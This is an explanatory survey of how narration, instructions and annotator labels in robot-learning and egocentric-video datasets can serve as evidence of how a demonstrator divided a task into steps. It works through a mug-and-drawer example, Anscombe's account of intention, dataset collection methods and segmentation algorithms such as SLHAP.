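# Narration and language labels as evidence of how a demonstrator meant to divide a task

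## What can words add to a demonstration?

Learning from demonstration, or imitation learning, means teaching a machine a task by showing it the task instead of writing out rules. A person or program, called the demonstrator, performs the task while cameras or the robot's own sensors record it. The recording, which may be video, robot motion or both, is called the demonstration. A learning algorithm uses it to produce a policy, which is a rule that maps what the robot observes, and any instruction it has received, to its next action.

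Recordings of demonstrations often come with language. A cook talks to the camera, someone steering a robot arm says aloud what she is about to do, or a stranger later captions each segment of the recording. Researchers use this language for many purposes, including deciding where one step of a task ends and the next begins. This last use assumes that the words follow the division the demonstrator had in mind, an assumption that can fail in more than one way.

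### Why a learner wants steps

In *Yell At Your Robot*, Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024) studied long tasks such as packing three items into a plastic bag, where one failed stage spoils the whole task. If a task has ten independent stages that each succeed 95% of the time, the whole task succeeds about 60% of the time. To address this, they used two policies. A high-level policy picks an instruction such as "pick up the bag", and a low-level policy carries it out. When a stage goes wrong, the high-level policy can order a repair. To train these policies, someone has to split the recorded demonstrations into segments and label each one.

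Steps also reduce the search needed for planning. A subgoal is an intermediate state to reach on the way to the final goal. *Learning Rational Subgoals from Demonstrations and Instructions* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the value of subgoals with a simple crafting game. A planner that has to make a boat from nothing must search for one long chain of moves. Given "having an axe" and "having wood" as useful subgoals, it can search for several short chains instead, and it can recombine the same pieces for new instructions.

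People seem to divide tasks to save planning effort. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who finds it easier to plan a route from work to the post office by way of a familiar café. In the experiment, 806 people worked on 30 small networks of states, and their answers fitted this explanation better than rival theories of what an ideal planner would do, though a rule of thumb, "choose the states that many shortest routes pass through", fitted best. Abstract networks are very different from a kitchen, but the result gives some reason to think that a demonstrator has a decomposition in mind, that is, a division of the task into steps, possibly with steps inside steps. The example also suggests that her steps may not all be useful to a robot, since the café helps her because she knows the way there,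 and a robot with a good map doesn't need it.

Motion alone will not recover how the demonstrator meant to divide the task. *Learning Options via Compression* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) explains that the usual training objective rewards a set of skills for reproducing the recordings, and many divisions do so equally well, including one skill for each whole recording and a new skill at every instant. The paper's method chooses among these divisions by preferring skills that give a short description of the data. This is a sensible test of whether a step will be reusable, but it does not consider what the demonstrator meant.

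### A mug and a drawer

Suppose a woman takes 30 seconds to put a mug away and talks a little as she does it.

| Seconds | What she does | What she says |
|---|---|---|
| 0–8 | opens a drawer | "open the drawer" (1–2 s) |
| 8–14 | picks up a mug | "now the mug goes in" (12–13 s) |
| 14–18 | wipes the mug | |
| 18–24 | puts the mug in the drawer | |
| 24–30 | closes the drawer | "and close it" (25–26 s) |

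Her three remarks are live narration, which means what a demonstrator says while performing the task. She never mentions the wiping.

A boundary is the moment at which one step ends and the next begins. The table lists four candidates, at 8, 14, 18 and 24 seconds. Each may or may not have been a boundary for her, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 ways of dividing the half-minute into consecutive steps, from a single step ("put the mug away") to all five. If a learner takes her first and last remarks as the names of complete steps, the boundaries at 8 and 24 seconds are fixed, those at 14 and 18 stay open, and four divisions remain. The learner still can't tell from her remarks whether picking up, wiping and placing were one step for her, or two, or three.

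The demonstrator's reason for wiping the mug matters to the robot's task because the next mug may be clean. The robot should wipe that mug too if wiping is part of putting anything in this drawer, but not if she wiped the first one because it was wet. The same 30 seconds of motion fit both readings. They differ in the intended decomposition, the division into steps that guided the demonstrator during the performance.

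The five rows of the table reflect a choice of granularity, which is how fine or coarse the named steps are. Opening a drawer, for example, could be split into reaching, gripping and pulling. The choice depends on what people are interested in. *Organisation of event files* gives the example of "making tea", which can be split into opening a cupboard, taking out a cup and so on if those steps are of interest. Mura, Petersen and colleagues (2013), in *IBES*, measured the effect. Twelve people watched a 72-second video of someone changing a laptop's memory and pressed a button whenever one meaningful event ended and another began. They marked 4.6 events on average when asked to find coarse ones and 12.0 when asked to find fine ones. Twenty other people divided the same video into steps for an instruction manual, and their average fell between those two. None of these viewers was wrong about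 the video, so a learner should not count a difference in granularity as an error.

### Three questions about a sentence

One can ask whether a sentence that accompanies a demonstration describes the behaviour correctly, whether it comes at the right moment, and whether it names a step that the demonstrator had in mind.

The remark "now the mug goes in" is true but badly timed, because she says it while picking the mug up, and the placing starts five seconds after she stops talking. A learner that matched the words to the images recorded as she spoke would conclude that "goes in" means lifting a mug off a counter. Temporal alignment, which matches each sentence to the stretch of the recording it describes, is meant to prevent this error. On the third question, she very probably did have the placing in mind, and that may be why she spoke early. But perhaps her step was the larger one of putting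 the mug away, which ran from 8 to 24 seconds. In that case she made the remark during the step it names, and its timing is fine. Answering the second question, about timing, therefore sometimes requires first guessing how finely she divided the task.

Many sentences in instructional videos don't describe anything the viewer can see. *What You Say Is What You Show* (2023), which presents a model for detecting whether a video shows the action its narrator describes, lists several kinds. Some are asides ("this dish smells amazing"). Others offer an alternative, as when a cook shredding cheese by hand mentions that a food processor would also work. She doesn't use one, so the remark matches no moment in the video, and it was not part of her plan. "Next we wait for 30 minutes" is a harder case. The video doesn't show the wait, but it may still be a step in the recipe, and a learner that discards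 every sentence without matching footage will miss it.

Han, Xie and Zisserman (2022), in *Temporal Alignment Networks for Long-term Video*, first ask whether a sentence is alignable, meaning that the video somewhere shows what it describes. They then ask where it belongs, since speakers may explain an action before or after doing it, or explain actions in a different order. Fried, Alayrac and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Segment Actions from Observation and Narration*, study action segmentation, the task of finding the stretches of a video in which steps occur and identifying each step. They quote a remark that shows how easily a keyword can mislead. In "let the milk cool before pouring it", the speaker mentions pouring but is telling viewers not to pour yet.

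A viewer can settle both of those questions by pausing the recording. The third is a different kind of question, and its classic treatment is the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* retells her example of a man at a pump who is moving his arm up and down, pumping water, clicking out a steady rhythm and making a funny shadow on the rock behind him. All four descriptions may be true of the same movement, but he may be doing only some of these things intentionally. Likewise, if the spoons rattle when the mug goes into the drawer, "she rattles the spoons" is true and a viewer can time it to the tenth of a second, but rattling the spoons is not one of her steps.

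Anscombe tells such descriptions apart by asking "Why?". The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) explains that the man moves his arm because he is pumping water, and pumps water because he is replenishing the house's supply. Each answer gives a wider description of what he is doing, so the answers run from means to end and have the same structure as a decomposition with steps inside steps. Someone who replies "I didn't know I was doing that", as our demonstrator might about the spoons, shows that she was not doing it intentionally.

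The wiping passes this test, since she knows that she is wiping and could say why. It is less clear whether the wiping was a step for her, because people can do something on purpose without having planned it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives the example of waving an arm intentionally without planning to in advance. Perhaps she noticed a wet rim at second 14. In that case, the wiping became a step at that moment and guided her for four seconds, and no plan announced at second 0 could have included it. Or perhaps she wipes every mug she picks up, as automatically as she closes her fingers round the handle, and felt no boundary before or after it. Her silence is consistent with both possibilities. It also doesn't show that the wiping was accidental, since she says nothing about picking up the mug either, and she clearly did that on purpose.

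### Who speaks, and when

A recording cannot answer the third question, so it matters a great deal where a sentence came from. In another of Anscombe's examples, a man goes round a town with a shopping list. If he wrote the list, it expresses his intention; if his wife gave it to him, it is an order. A detective follows him and lists what he buys. If the man's list has butter on it and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and it would be absurd to correct it by changing the list. If the detective's list has butter on it when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's list.

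The words that accompany a demonstration can come from the demonstrator, an instructor or an annotator. The demonstrator can speak for herself. An instructor tells her or the robot what to do. An annotator is someone other than the demonstrator who labels a recording and has to infer what she meant. Each of them can comment before, during or after the performance, and the mug example includes a sentence or a signal for every combination.

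| | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Demonstrator** | "I'm going to put this mug away": her plan, as far as it goes | "Now the mug goes in": what is on her mind as she speaks | "I gave it a wipe, it was wet": unspoken steps and reasons, if she remembers them rightly |
| **Instructor** | "Put the mug in the drawer": the instructor's wish, and her aim if she obeys | "Dry it first": a gap between the performance and the wish | "You needn't have wiped it": the instructor's standard, not her plan |
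| **Annotator** | "Open, pick up, place, close": what an outsider expects of such a task | A button press at second 14: a boundary that an onlooker can see | "Wipes the mug, 14–18 s": what happened, perhaps with a guess at the purpose |

The demonstrator's own words are the most direct evidence, but what they reveal depends on whether they come before, during or after the demonstration. In *Multimodal Robot Programming by Demonstration* (2023), people spoke aloud while guiding a robot arm by hand. One began by summarizing the whole job, which was to put blocks into matching holes, first the blue, then the yellow, then the red. That summary gives the order of the large steps but leaves out the smaller steps within them. Others talked as they moved, and some of their remarks named no step, such as "Make sure that when the gripper closes it's not gonna hit the table". This warning is still evidence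 of intention, which the motion alone would hardly reveal, because in a good demonstration the gripper never hits the table. Retrospective narration, given afterwards from memory or while watching the recording, can fill in the wiping and the reason for it, though people's reports on their own conduct have limits.

In Shi and colleagues' procedure, the operator names a skill and then steers the robot through it. This timing is useful because her words come just before the boundary and state an intention she has not yet carried out. She also presses one foot pedal for a new instruction and another for a correction. The pedals let the researchers filter mistakes out of the training data, but they also record whether a movement was the next step on her list or a repair to the last one. A similar pedal would have given us some evidence about the wiping. However, the operator must have steps she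 can name, so the procedure may produce some of the tidiness it records. This would be an instance of reactivity, a change in a performance caused by having to talk about it.

An instructor's words can come before the behaviour and cause it. In *Talk Through It* (2024), a user types commands for single motions, and the robot executes them in sequence to produce a demonstration of a task such as sweeping dust into a dustpan. The division into steps is certain because the commands created it, but it is the user's division, and the robot need not have one. By contrast, a human demonstrator who hears "put the mug in the drawer" adopts the goal and divides the work as she likes. According to *Multi-Granularity Language-Guided Imitation Learning via Instruction Decomposition* (2026), most existing language-guided datasets have one instruction for an entire demonstration, and an instruction that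 broad carries no information about steps.

Annotators work from what they can see and what they know about the task, and sometimes they rely mainly on the latter. For *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026), people divided robot recordings by hand into labelled intervals without gaps or overlaps. In a puzzle-placing task, the number of intervals ranged from four to six, depending on whether the operator had returned the arm to its resting position between placements. These labels follow the motion, but it is unclear whether the operator meant the return as a step or made it out of habit. In a button-pressing task, one label is "observe and memorize the color sequence". A camera can't record memorising, so this label is based on the design of the task. It is very likely right, because the task makes no sense otherwise.

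An annotator can even write the steps before looking at the performance. *Task Robustness via Re-Labelling Vision-Action Robot Data* (2026) gives a vision-language model, a program that produces text from images and text, the name of the task and the first frame of the recording. The model writes a list of subtasks, then looks for them in the video in a second pass. The researchers found by inspection that this gave better divisions than asking for the cuts in a single pass. For the mug, the list would probably be "open, pick up, place, close". It would include wiping only if the mug looked dirty in the first frame; otherwise, the four seconds of wiping would end up inside a neighbouring step or outside all of them. *MimicGen* (2023) goes further and uses a program to detect the end of each subtask from the state of the robot and the objects, which finds exactly the events that its designers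 chose to define.

The grammar of a sentence does not show whether it was written before or after a demonstration. A step instruction names one step and is given before the performance, or written as if it had been. A hindsight label is a description or instruction that someone writes afterward to fit what a recording shows. A sentence can be both, as in *Multi-Granularity Language-Guided Imitation Learning via Instruction Decomposition*, where an algorithm picks out moments from the robot's state and a language model writes a fine-grained instruction for each. These instructions read like orders, but nobody gave them to the demonstrator, so if one disagrees with the recording, it is the label that needs correcting.

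The labels in one dataset can also come from different people. For *REASSEMBLE* (2025), operators narrated their actions while steering a robot through the assembly and disassembly of a board, and the researchers added finer skill labels by hand after the recording. "Approach" covers the free movement of a held object until it first touches the socket, and "align" covers the search for the right position after that. These skill labels therefore reflect the researchers' analysis of the motion rather than the operator's own account.

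## How is language collected in robot and video datasets?

Most researchers who train on a dataset never meet the people recorded in it. They receive the language as text paired with a recording, so they depend on the dataset's makers to explain who wrote it and when.

### Orders given first

*RT-1* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes about 130,000 demonstrations that operators recorded with 13 robots over 17 months, in rooms modelled on office kitchens. Each demonstration is labelled with one of 744 instructions, such as "place water bottle upright". The label is good evidence of the operator's goal, because software picked the instruction and the robot relayed it to the operator before the episode began. The paper calls the label the instruction "that the robot just performed", which could suggest that it was added afterwards.

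An instruction is poor evidence of the demonstrator's steps, because a person can carry out one of these instructions in two to four seconds and there isn't much to divide. For longer tests, Brohan and colleagues used a separate planning system that strings together about ten such instructions, for instance to clear a table, so a whole task in the training data becomes a single step in these tests. About a fifth of the instructions join two actions, as in "pick green jalapeno chip bag from paper bowl and place on counter", but the label doesn't record when picking ends and placing begins.

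Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, collected commands for individual steps of a task. Their system is a vision-language-action model, a policy built on a model that already handles images and text. Expert users watched a robot and chose one command after another, such as "pick up the plate", while a previously trained policy moved the robot. The users demonstrated only the sequence of commands. As with the typed commands in *Talk Through It*, the boundaries are known because each command starts a movement. However, the commands depend on what the robot can do as well as on how the user would divide the task. Someone who thinks of "clearing the table" as one step has to break it up if the policy has only learned to handle single plates, and if a plate slips she may repeat a command without thinking of the second attempt as a new step.

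Black and colleagues also labeled subtasks by hand in robot recordings that contain several. These labels look the same as the live commands, and the model trains on both, but only the live commands record what someone decided to do next.

### Captions written afterwards

*BridgeData V2* (2023) contains 50,365 demonstrations of 13 skills in 24 environments. Crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, wrote its instructions after the robot had finished. *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) contains about 76,000 demonstrations from many laboratories and homes, and it used both orders and captions. The orders came from software that, during recording, suggested a task to the operator from a list of those possible in the scene. The captions came from crowd workers, who watched the video later and wrote up to three sentences per demonstration. Most users of the dataset train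 on the captions. A model trained only on them learns from an onlooker's guess at the goal, even though the goal had been stated in advance.

Some labels were evidently written by people trying to view the recordings afterward, not given to operators as instructions. *Let's Talk About Language! Investigating Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets*, by Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues, reports that the instructions in BRIDGE, the predecessor of *BridgeData V2*, include "video frames not showing" and "Picture is not downloading, not able to view". Another BRIDGE label, "end effector reaching knife", describes a movement of the robot's hand (the end effector) but not its purpose.

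For *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation* (2021), crowd workers labelled recordings that had no human demonstrator. The 3,000 episodes came from a program that was learning by trial and error, and some of its behaviour was close to random. Two workers described each episode, and the researchers dropped those in which the workers saw the robot do nothing or couldn't tell what it was doing, which left 1,600. The remaining instructions look like any others, although no human demonstrator had planned the behaviour in words.

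### Asking the person who did it

For the EPIC-KITCHENS dataset, introduced in *Scaling Egocentric Vision* (Damen, Doughty and colleagues, 2018), 32 people filmed themselves in their own kitchens with a head-mounted camera. Afterwards they watched the recordings and named their actions aloud without pausing the video. The cooks therefore chose which actions to name, but crowd workers, who also transcribed the speech, marked exactly when each action started and ended.

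Running commentary can fall behind the action in a kitchen. While the speaker says "take the plate", she may already have put it down and opened a cupboard. For the larger version of the dataset, described in *Rescaling Egocentric Vision* (2020), narrators could pause the video to speak, and the new annotations contained 54% more actions per minute. The old method had probably left out actions that people would have named if they had had time, although some of the increase may come from the new recordings. In the mug example of the previous section, the demonstrator never mentions the wiping, which takes four seconds. Her silence would be weak evidence that she didn't count it as a step under the first EPIC-KITCHENS procedure, and somewhat stronger evidence under the later one. However, a person who can stop the video at every movement may also name movements that she never thought about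 while cooking.

Ego-Exo4D (Grauman, Westbury and colleagues, 2023) shows skilled activities from the performer's viewpoint and from outside. Some participants narrated live, explaining what they were doing and why, as in a tutorial. Their reasons are valuable because they can connect a small movement to the step it serves. But a participant giving a tutorial may also organise the task as she would for a pupil. The dataset also includes annotators' descriptions of each action and experts' comments on how well the person performs.

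Strangers narrated the earlier Ego4D (Grauman, Westbury and colleagues, 2021), which contains over 3,000 hours of daily life filmed with head-mounted cameras. Two annotators independently watched each clip, paused whenever the camera wearer did something new, and typed a short sentence. They wrote about 13 sentences a minute on average, so most of the sentences name single movements, such as picking up a knife. The annotators never spoke to the camera wearer, and to write "prepares the vegetables for the soup" they would have had to know what she was cooking.

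### Speech meant for an audience

HowTo100M (Miech, Zhukov and colleagues, 2019) uses narration that was not recorded for research. It consists of about 1.2 million narrated instructional videos from YouTube, cut into 136 million clips using the subtitles and their timings. Automatic speech recognition produced most of the subtitles. The speaker is often the demonstrator, so the subtitles may contain her own description of the task. But each clip begins and ends where the speech recogniser split the subtitles, so clip boundaries are not evidence of boundaries between steps. The speaker also knows that people are watching, and may mention a step only because beginners forget it.

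CrossTask (Zhukov, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) combines this kind of speech with a list of general steps for each task, such as making pancakes. The lists are based on the how-to site wikiHow. Annotators marked where the steps occur in videos of 18 main tasks, but the demonstrators had no part in writing the lists and may never have seen them.

| Dataset | Whose words | When | One sentence covers | Was the demonstrator consulted? |
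|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | the researchers' | before | a short task | no, she followed them |
| π0.5, live commands | an expert user's | before each step | one step | the user demonstrates the steps, the robot moves |
| *BridgeData V2* | crowd workers' | after | a whole recording | no |
| DROID | crowd workers' | after | a whole recording | no |
| EPIC-KITCHENS, 2018 | the demonstrator's | after, with the video running | one action | yes |
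| EPIC-KITCHENS, 2020 | the demonstrator's | after, with pauses | one action | yes |
| Ego-Exo4D, narrate-and-act | the demonstrator's | during | an action, often with a reason | yes |
| Ego4D | annotators' | after | one small action | no |
| HowTo100M | the video's speaker's | during, or dubbed later | a few seconds of speech | she is often the speaker |
| CrossTask, step lists | wikiHow writers' | independently of the video | one step | no |

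### How varied the instructions are

*Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* (Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues, 2026) audits the language of five datasets used for vision-language-action models. Four of them (RT-1, BRIDGE, TacoPlay and Language Table) belong to Open X-Embodiment, a collection of robot data from many groups. The fifth, LIBERO, is a set of simulated household tasks. For comparison, the audit also covers ALFRED, which has much richer step-by-step instructions for simulated housework, and SCOUT, which records people talking to a robot as it explores a building.

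The audit measures repetition, meaning and grammar. Some of its figures are these:

| Dataset | Different sentences | Different words | Compression ratio | Dimensions of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 577 | 49 | 118 | 33 |
| TacoPlay | 403 | 74 | 159 | 42 |
| LIBERO | 112 | 79 | 135 | 34 |
| Language Table | 127,370 | 928 | 57 | 86 |
| BRIDGE | 11,693 | 1,189 | 65 | 125 |
| SCOUT | 8,795 | 1,631 | 5 | 148 |
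| ALFRED | 126,005 | 2,627 | 6 | 159 |

The compression ratio is the factor by which gzip, a standard compression program, shrinks the text, and it is higher for repetitive text. For the last column, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the auditors count the independent directions needed to capture 95% of the variation among these lists. A higher count suggests more varied content.

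The audit's best-known figure is that fewer than 2% of the sentences in each of the five robot datasets are unique. For RT-1 it reports 0.02% of 3.7 million sentences, but the dataset has only about 130,000 episodes with one instruction each. That makes 28 sentences per episode, so the auditors probably counted the same instruction again at every recorded time step. Counted by episode, the share would be about 0.4%, and each unique sentence would describe about 225 demonstrations on average. This is still a lot of repetition, though a policy needs many examples of the same task. Counting copies would also inflate the compression ratio. The repetition looks less severe when measured by the overlap in wording between randomly drawn pairs of sentences. RT-1 scores 0.19 and ALFRED 0.21 on this measure, where a lower score means less overlap.

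The counts of different words don't have this problem, and they matter more for finding steps. Wanna and colleagues list all 49 different words in RT-1. They include "and" but not "then", "first", "before" or "until". An instruction made from these words can join two actions but has hardly any other way to express how one step depends on another.

Conditionals are nearly absent from these datasets. The audit finds none in RT-1, TacoPlay or LIBERO, six in Language Table and two in BRIDGE. The group's earlier paper quotes two from BRIDGE, but in both "if" is a typo for "of", as in "place it on the middle if the table". The robot in the mug example needs a conditional such as "If it's wet, wipe it" to know whether to wipe the next mug, and it couldn't work this out from thousands of sentences of the form "put the mug in the drawer".

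Multi-step instructions are much more common, but the auditors had trouble recognising them. In Language Table, a human judge and the automatic labels agreed on this category with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Wanna and colleagues trace this to sentences like "move X and Y", which have one verb but require the robot to make two movements. Such a sentence names one step if you count verbs and two if you count movements, and the person who wrote it may not have been counting either. The audit covers only text, so it doesn't show how often an instruction matches its recording.

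### When the picture gives the label away

Suppose that every recording that begins with a mug on this counter and a closed drawer has the label "put the mug in the drawer". A learner that has seen the first frame can then predict the label with certainty. Write *S* for the scene, *L* for the label and *D* for a division of the task into steps. If the scene determines the label, then

p(*D* | *S*, *L*) = p(*D* | *S*),

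which means that reading the label leaves the probability of every division where it was. All 16 ways of dividing the half-minute are as likely as before.

Now suppose that half of the recordings from the same kitchen are labeled "put the mug away" and the other half "dry the mug and put it away". The label gives the learner one bit of information that it could not have guessed from the first frame, and that bit is evidence about whether drying the mug was a step. But an unpredictable label doesn't always show how the operator divided the movement. If a counter holds an apple and a can, the learner can't guess "pick apple" from the first frame either, and that label only identifies which object to take.

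Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce recorded actions, so if the scene is enough to predict them, the policy need not learn what the words mean. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) tested policies that succeed on more than 90% of the standard LIBERO tasks, in which test scenes closely resemble training scenes. The policies produced the same movements when given corrupted instructions or strings of nonsense, and still reached for the usual place when an irrelevant object replaced the target. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) separately varied camera position, the robot's starting posture, wording and other conditions. Modest changes to some of these reduced success from 95% to below 30%. Changes in wording had little effect, and further tests suggested that the policies largely ignored the instruction.

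An experiment in the earlier paper by Wanna and colleagues seems to show the opposite. They gave OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model, reworded instructions for ten LIBERO tasks, such as "In the basket, place both the cream cheese and the butter". A language model had written the new versions to depart from the usual verbs and sentence patterns. Average success fell from 0.66 to 0.32. A policy that ignored its instructions would have done equally well with either wording, so OpenVLA did respond to language, but apparently more to familiar phrasing than to meaning. Each version of each task had only five trials, so the average is more reliable than the result for any single task. A policy that ignores its instructions, or responds mainly to their phrasing, gives no reason to trust its behaviour as a test of whether its training labels named the right steps.

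A fairer test gives the robot several possible targets. Black and colleagues put various objects on a kitchen counter and counted how often the robot picked up the one named in the command. The robot can't tell which object is correct from the picture alone, so it has to make some use of the words to succeed.

Predictability isn't always a fault. The π0.5 model chooses a subtask and then an action, according to

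π(*a*, *ℓ̂* | *o*, *ℓ*) = π(*a* | *o*, *ℓ̂*) × π(*ℓ̂* | *o*, *ℓ*),

where *o* is what the robot observes, *ℓ* the overall task, *ℓ̂* the subtask and *a* the movement. The second factor is a prediction of the subtask from the scene and the task. A robot that has to clean an unfamiliar kitchen needs subtasks it can predict in this way. But the more completely a recording predicts its own step labels, the less those labels can add to it as evidence of what one particular demonstrator had in mind.

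### Storing steps along the recording

Until recently, datasets in the format of LeRobot, Hugging Face's open-source robot learning library, had one task sentence per episode. Hugging Face's *Extensive Language Support in LeRobot Dataset* (2026) describes an extension that stores language throughout the recording, in two columns beside the video frames. One column holds information that stays true for a while, such as the plan, the active subtask and a short memory of what has happened. The other holds events at a single frame, such as a user's interruption or a question about the image.

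Each entry in the lasting column records when it became active and stays active until another entry of the same kind replaces it. The mug recording could have the plan "open the drawer, put the mug in, close it" from second 0, and the subtasks "open the drawer" from 0, "pick up the mug" from 8 and "place the mug" from 18. At second 15 the active subtask would be "pick up the mug", although she is wiping it. A separate entry at second 14 would fix this, but someone has to decide that wiping should have its own entry.

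In the pipeline that comes with the format, a vision-language model decides where to divide the episode. It receives frames sampled every half-second, each with the time printed on it, and first describes what it sees without guessing at the task. (The model in *Task Robustness via Re-Labelling Vision-Action Robot Data* instead started from the task's name and a list of expected steps.) In a second pass, it divides the episode under the rule that picking up an object, letting go of it, bringing it to a new place, and opening or closing a lid each begin a new step. Wiping a mug already in the hand is none of these, so a model following the rule would have no reason to cut at second 14.

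Hugging Face tested the pipeline on 100 robot and first-person videos that people had divided into 743 segments. The pipeline scored 0.197 out of 1 for finding the same segments. Where a segment did match, the label matched too 61% of the time, and the score for getting both right was 0.121. Part of the shortfall may come from a difference in granularity, since the human segments are only one way to divide these videos. Still, the pipeline is clearly weaker at finding boundaries than at labelling segments, but it is cheap enough to spread anyway, at about $1.20 in computing for 100 half-minute episodes.

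A LeRobot dataset could also hold a demonstrator's own account of her steps. But each language entry has fields for content, style, time, camera, tool calls and conversational role (such as user or assistant), and none for who wrote it. If the subtask column contains both a cook's own label, "wipe the mug", and the same label inferred by a model, a researcher who downloads the dataset can't tell which is which unless its makers recorded the source elsewhere.

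## How can the timing of speech locate the boundaries between steps?

A learner can get information from the timing of a demonstrator's speech even if it can't understand the words. When parents show things to infants, they exaggerate their movements, pause longer and more often, and talk in short bursts. Ugur, Baraglia and colleagues (2015), in *Use of speech and motion cues for bootstrapping complex action learning*, tried to use these habits with iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot.

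### Speech as a bare signal

The robot could already grasp, carry and release objects. A tutor showed it how to put an object into a container while a camera tracked the object and a microphone picked up sound. A pause in the object's movement or a burst of speech marked a subgoal, and the robot then tried to reach the subgoals one after another with its own actions.

The tutor gave four demonstrations. In one he neither paused nor spoke, and the robot found no subgoals. It tried to move the object straight to its final position without lifting it, and the container's wall blocked it. In another he moved the object along a rectangular path and paused on the way, which gave the robot the intermediate positions it needed. In a third he didn't pause but said "up" and "down" as he moved, and that worked too. Finally, he picked the object up, shook it while saying "here!", and put it in. The robot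 imitated this successfully as well.

The meaning of words such as "up" played no part in this, because the speech detector reacts to the energy of the sound, with one threshold for the start of an utterance and another for its end. Ugur and colleagues also point out that different thresholds produce different numbers of segments. More importantly, the tutor was an expert who knew which cues the robot used. In the group's earlier experiments, which used pauses alone, people who hadn't been told how the robot learned began to pause for it only slowly, after many failed attempts. The four trials therefore show that a robot can use well-timed words, but not that people time their words well.

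The woman with the mug says nothing at second 8, when the drawer is open, or at second 24, when the mug is inside it, though these are the states the robot needs as subgoals. A detector of this kind would instead use the scene during each of her three remarks, so it would record a drawer that has barely moved, a mug on its way up from the counter, and a drawer that has just begun to close.

A learner that understands the words still has to decide whether a remark marks the beginning of a step, its end or somewhere in between. In *Speech Enhanced Imitation Learning and Task Abstraction for Human-Robot Interaction* (2017), Stepputtis, Baral and Ben Amor chose the end. In their task, a robot hands over the parts of a wooden toolbox, and software turns the free speech that accompanies each demonstration into markers of completed subtasks, each made up of an action, an object and a time. Under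 this convention, if a demonstrator said "now the mug goes in" at second 13 and started the movement at second 18, the movement would be marked as complete five seconds before it started.

Their robot completed the assembly in eight of ten attempts after training with speech and in none of ten without it. This comparison shows how useful it is to name an object, but it does not test the timing of speech, because the robot had subtask boundaries in both versions. In the version without speech, someone marked them by pressing a button after each subtask. The robot then lacked the name of the object that mattered, and had to learn from 61 measurements at once instead of 19.

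While steering a robot to record the assembly dataset *REASSEMBLE*, operators spoke to label each step and pressed a key to mark the boundaries, so the researchers didn't rely on the timing of speech. This method is hard to improve on if the demonstrator can press a key while working. The remaining methods are for recordings without key presses.

### Trimming a step by comparing its occurrences

Mohseni-Kabir, Li and colleagues, in *Simultaneous Learning of Hierarchy and Primitives for Complex Robot Tasks*, start from the assumption that people do not begin talking exactly when a step begins or stop exactly when it ends. Their system, SLHAP, learned to change the wheels on a mock-up of a car from a person who named each small step while doing it, as in "Screw nut on left hub stud 1". There were eight such steps, among them picking up a nut, screwing it on and hanging a tire on its hub. (The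 system built larger steps out of these by asking the teacher questions.)

The algorithm that finds the boundaries has five stages:

1. **Enclosing section.** For each remark, it takes the stretch from the end of the previous remark to the start of the next one. The step should lie somewhere inside. It then joins the stretches for all occurrences of the same step into one long series, with a spacer between them.
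2. **Pattern mining.** A program called GrammarViz turns the movement into a string of symbols and searches the string for patterns that recur. It can handle only one measurement at a time, so Mohseni-Kabir and colleagues used the distance between the person's right hand and the object named in the remark. The results depend heavily on how coarse the symbols are, so the program runs with many settings and produces many candidate patterns.
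3. **Ranking.** The algorithm throws out patterns that run into a spacer or turn up more often than the step was performed. It scores the rest, either by length or by a density measure, which favours the stretches of movement that recurring patterns cover most consistently.
4. **Global selection.** Up to this point it has treated each step separately, so two neighbouring steps may claim the same seconds. It now tries combinations of patterns for the whole sequence, discards those with overlaps and keeps the one with the highest total score.
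5. **Choice of trajectory.** Every occurrence of the winning pattern is a slightly different movement. The algorithm compares them by dynamic time warping, which stretches and squeezes two recordings in time until they match as well as possible, and picks the occurrence that is closest on average to the others.

The first stage gives the remark "now the mug goes in" a section from second 2, when the previous remark ends, to second 25, when the next one starts. This section lasts 23 seconds, but the mug's movement takes six. It contains all four candidate boundaries, most of the drawer opening and the first second of the closing. It also overlaps with the section for "open the drawer", which covers everything up to second 12, so seconds 2 to 12 belong to both remarks.

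Timing alone can't narrow this down any further, so the evidence has to come from other occasions on which she puts something in the drawer. Suppose that on another day she takes a dry mug from the dishwasher and puts it straight in. Both recordings show her hand approaching the drawer, going down and coming out again, but only one shows the wiping, so the wiping isn't part of the recurring pattern. Both recordings also show the drawer being opened, which could pass for part of the same pattern. Global selection helps exclude it, because "open the drawer" fits those seconds better.

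The method fails if the context never changes. Mohseni-Kabir and colleagues explain that if one step always precedes another, no algorithm of this kind can find the boundary between them. The system can then either treat the two as one step or ask for short extra demonstrations that separate them. If the demonstrator wipes every mug, the system will probably treat wiping as part of putting the mug away, but if she wipes only some, it will leave the wiping out as a transition. This is a reasonable rule of thumb for a robot, but it relies on what she does regularly, and she may have wiped every mug in the recordings only because they were all wet. A pattern that also appears on its own elsewhere may not be a separate step for her either. Someone may think of "pick up the nut" and "screw it on" as a single step, even though she also picks up nuts for other reasons.

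To test the algorithm, the researchers recorded nine participants who each performed four sequences, with 24 occurrences of the eight steps in all. Two of the researchers then watched a clip of each movement that the algorithm had selected. They accepted 86% of the clips as viable, meaning that the clip accomplished the named step and contained no more than one step. They accepted 100% of the clips of large movements, such as picking up a tire, and 66% of the clips of small ones, such as screwing and unscrewing a nut.

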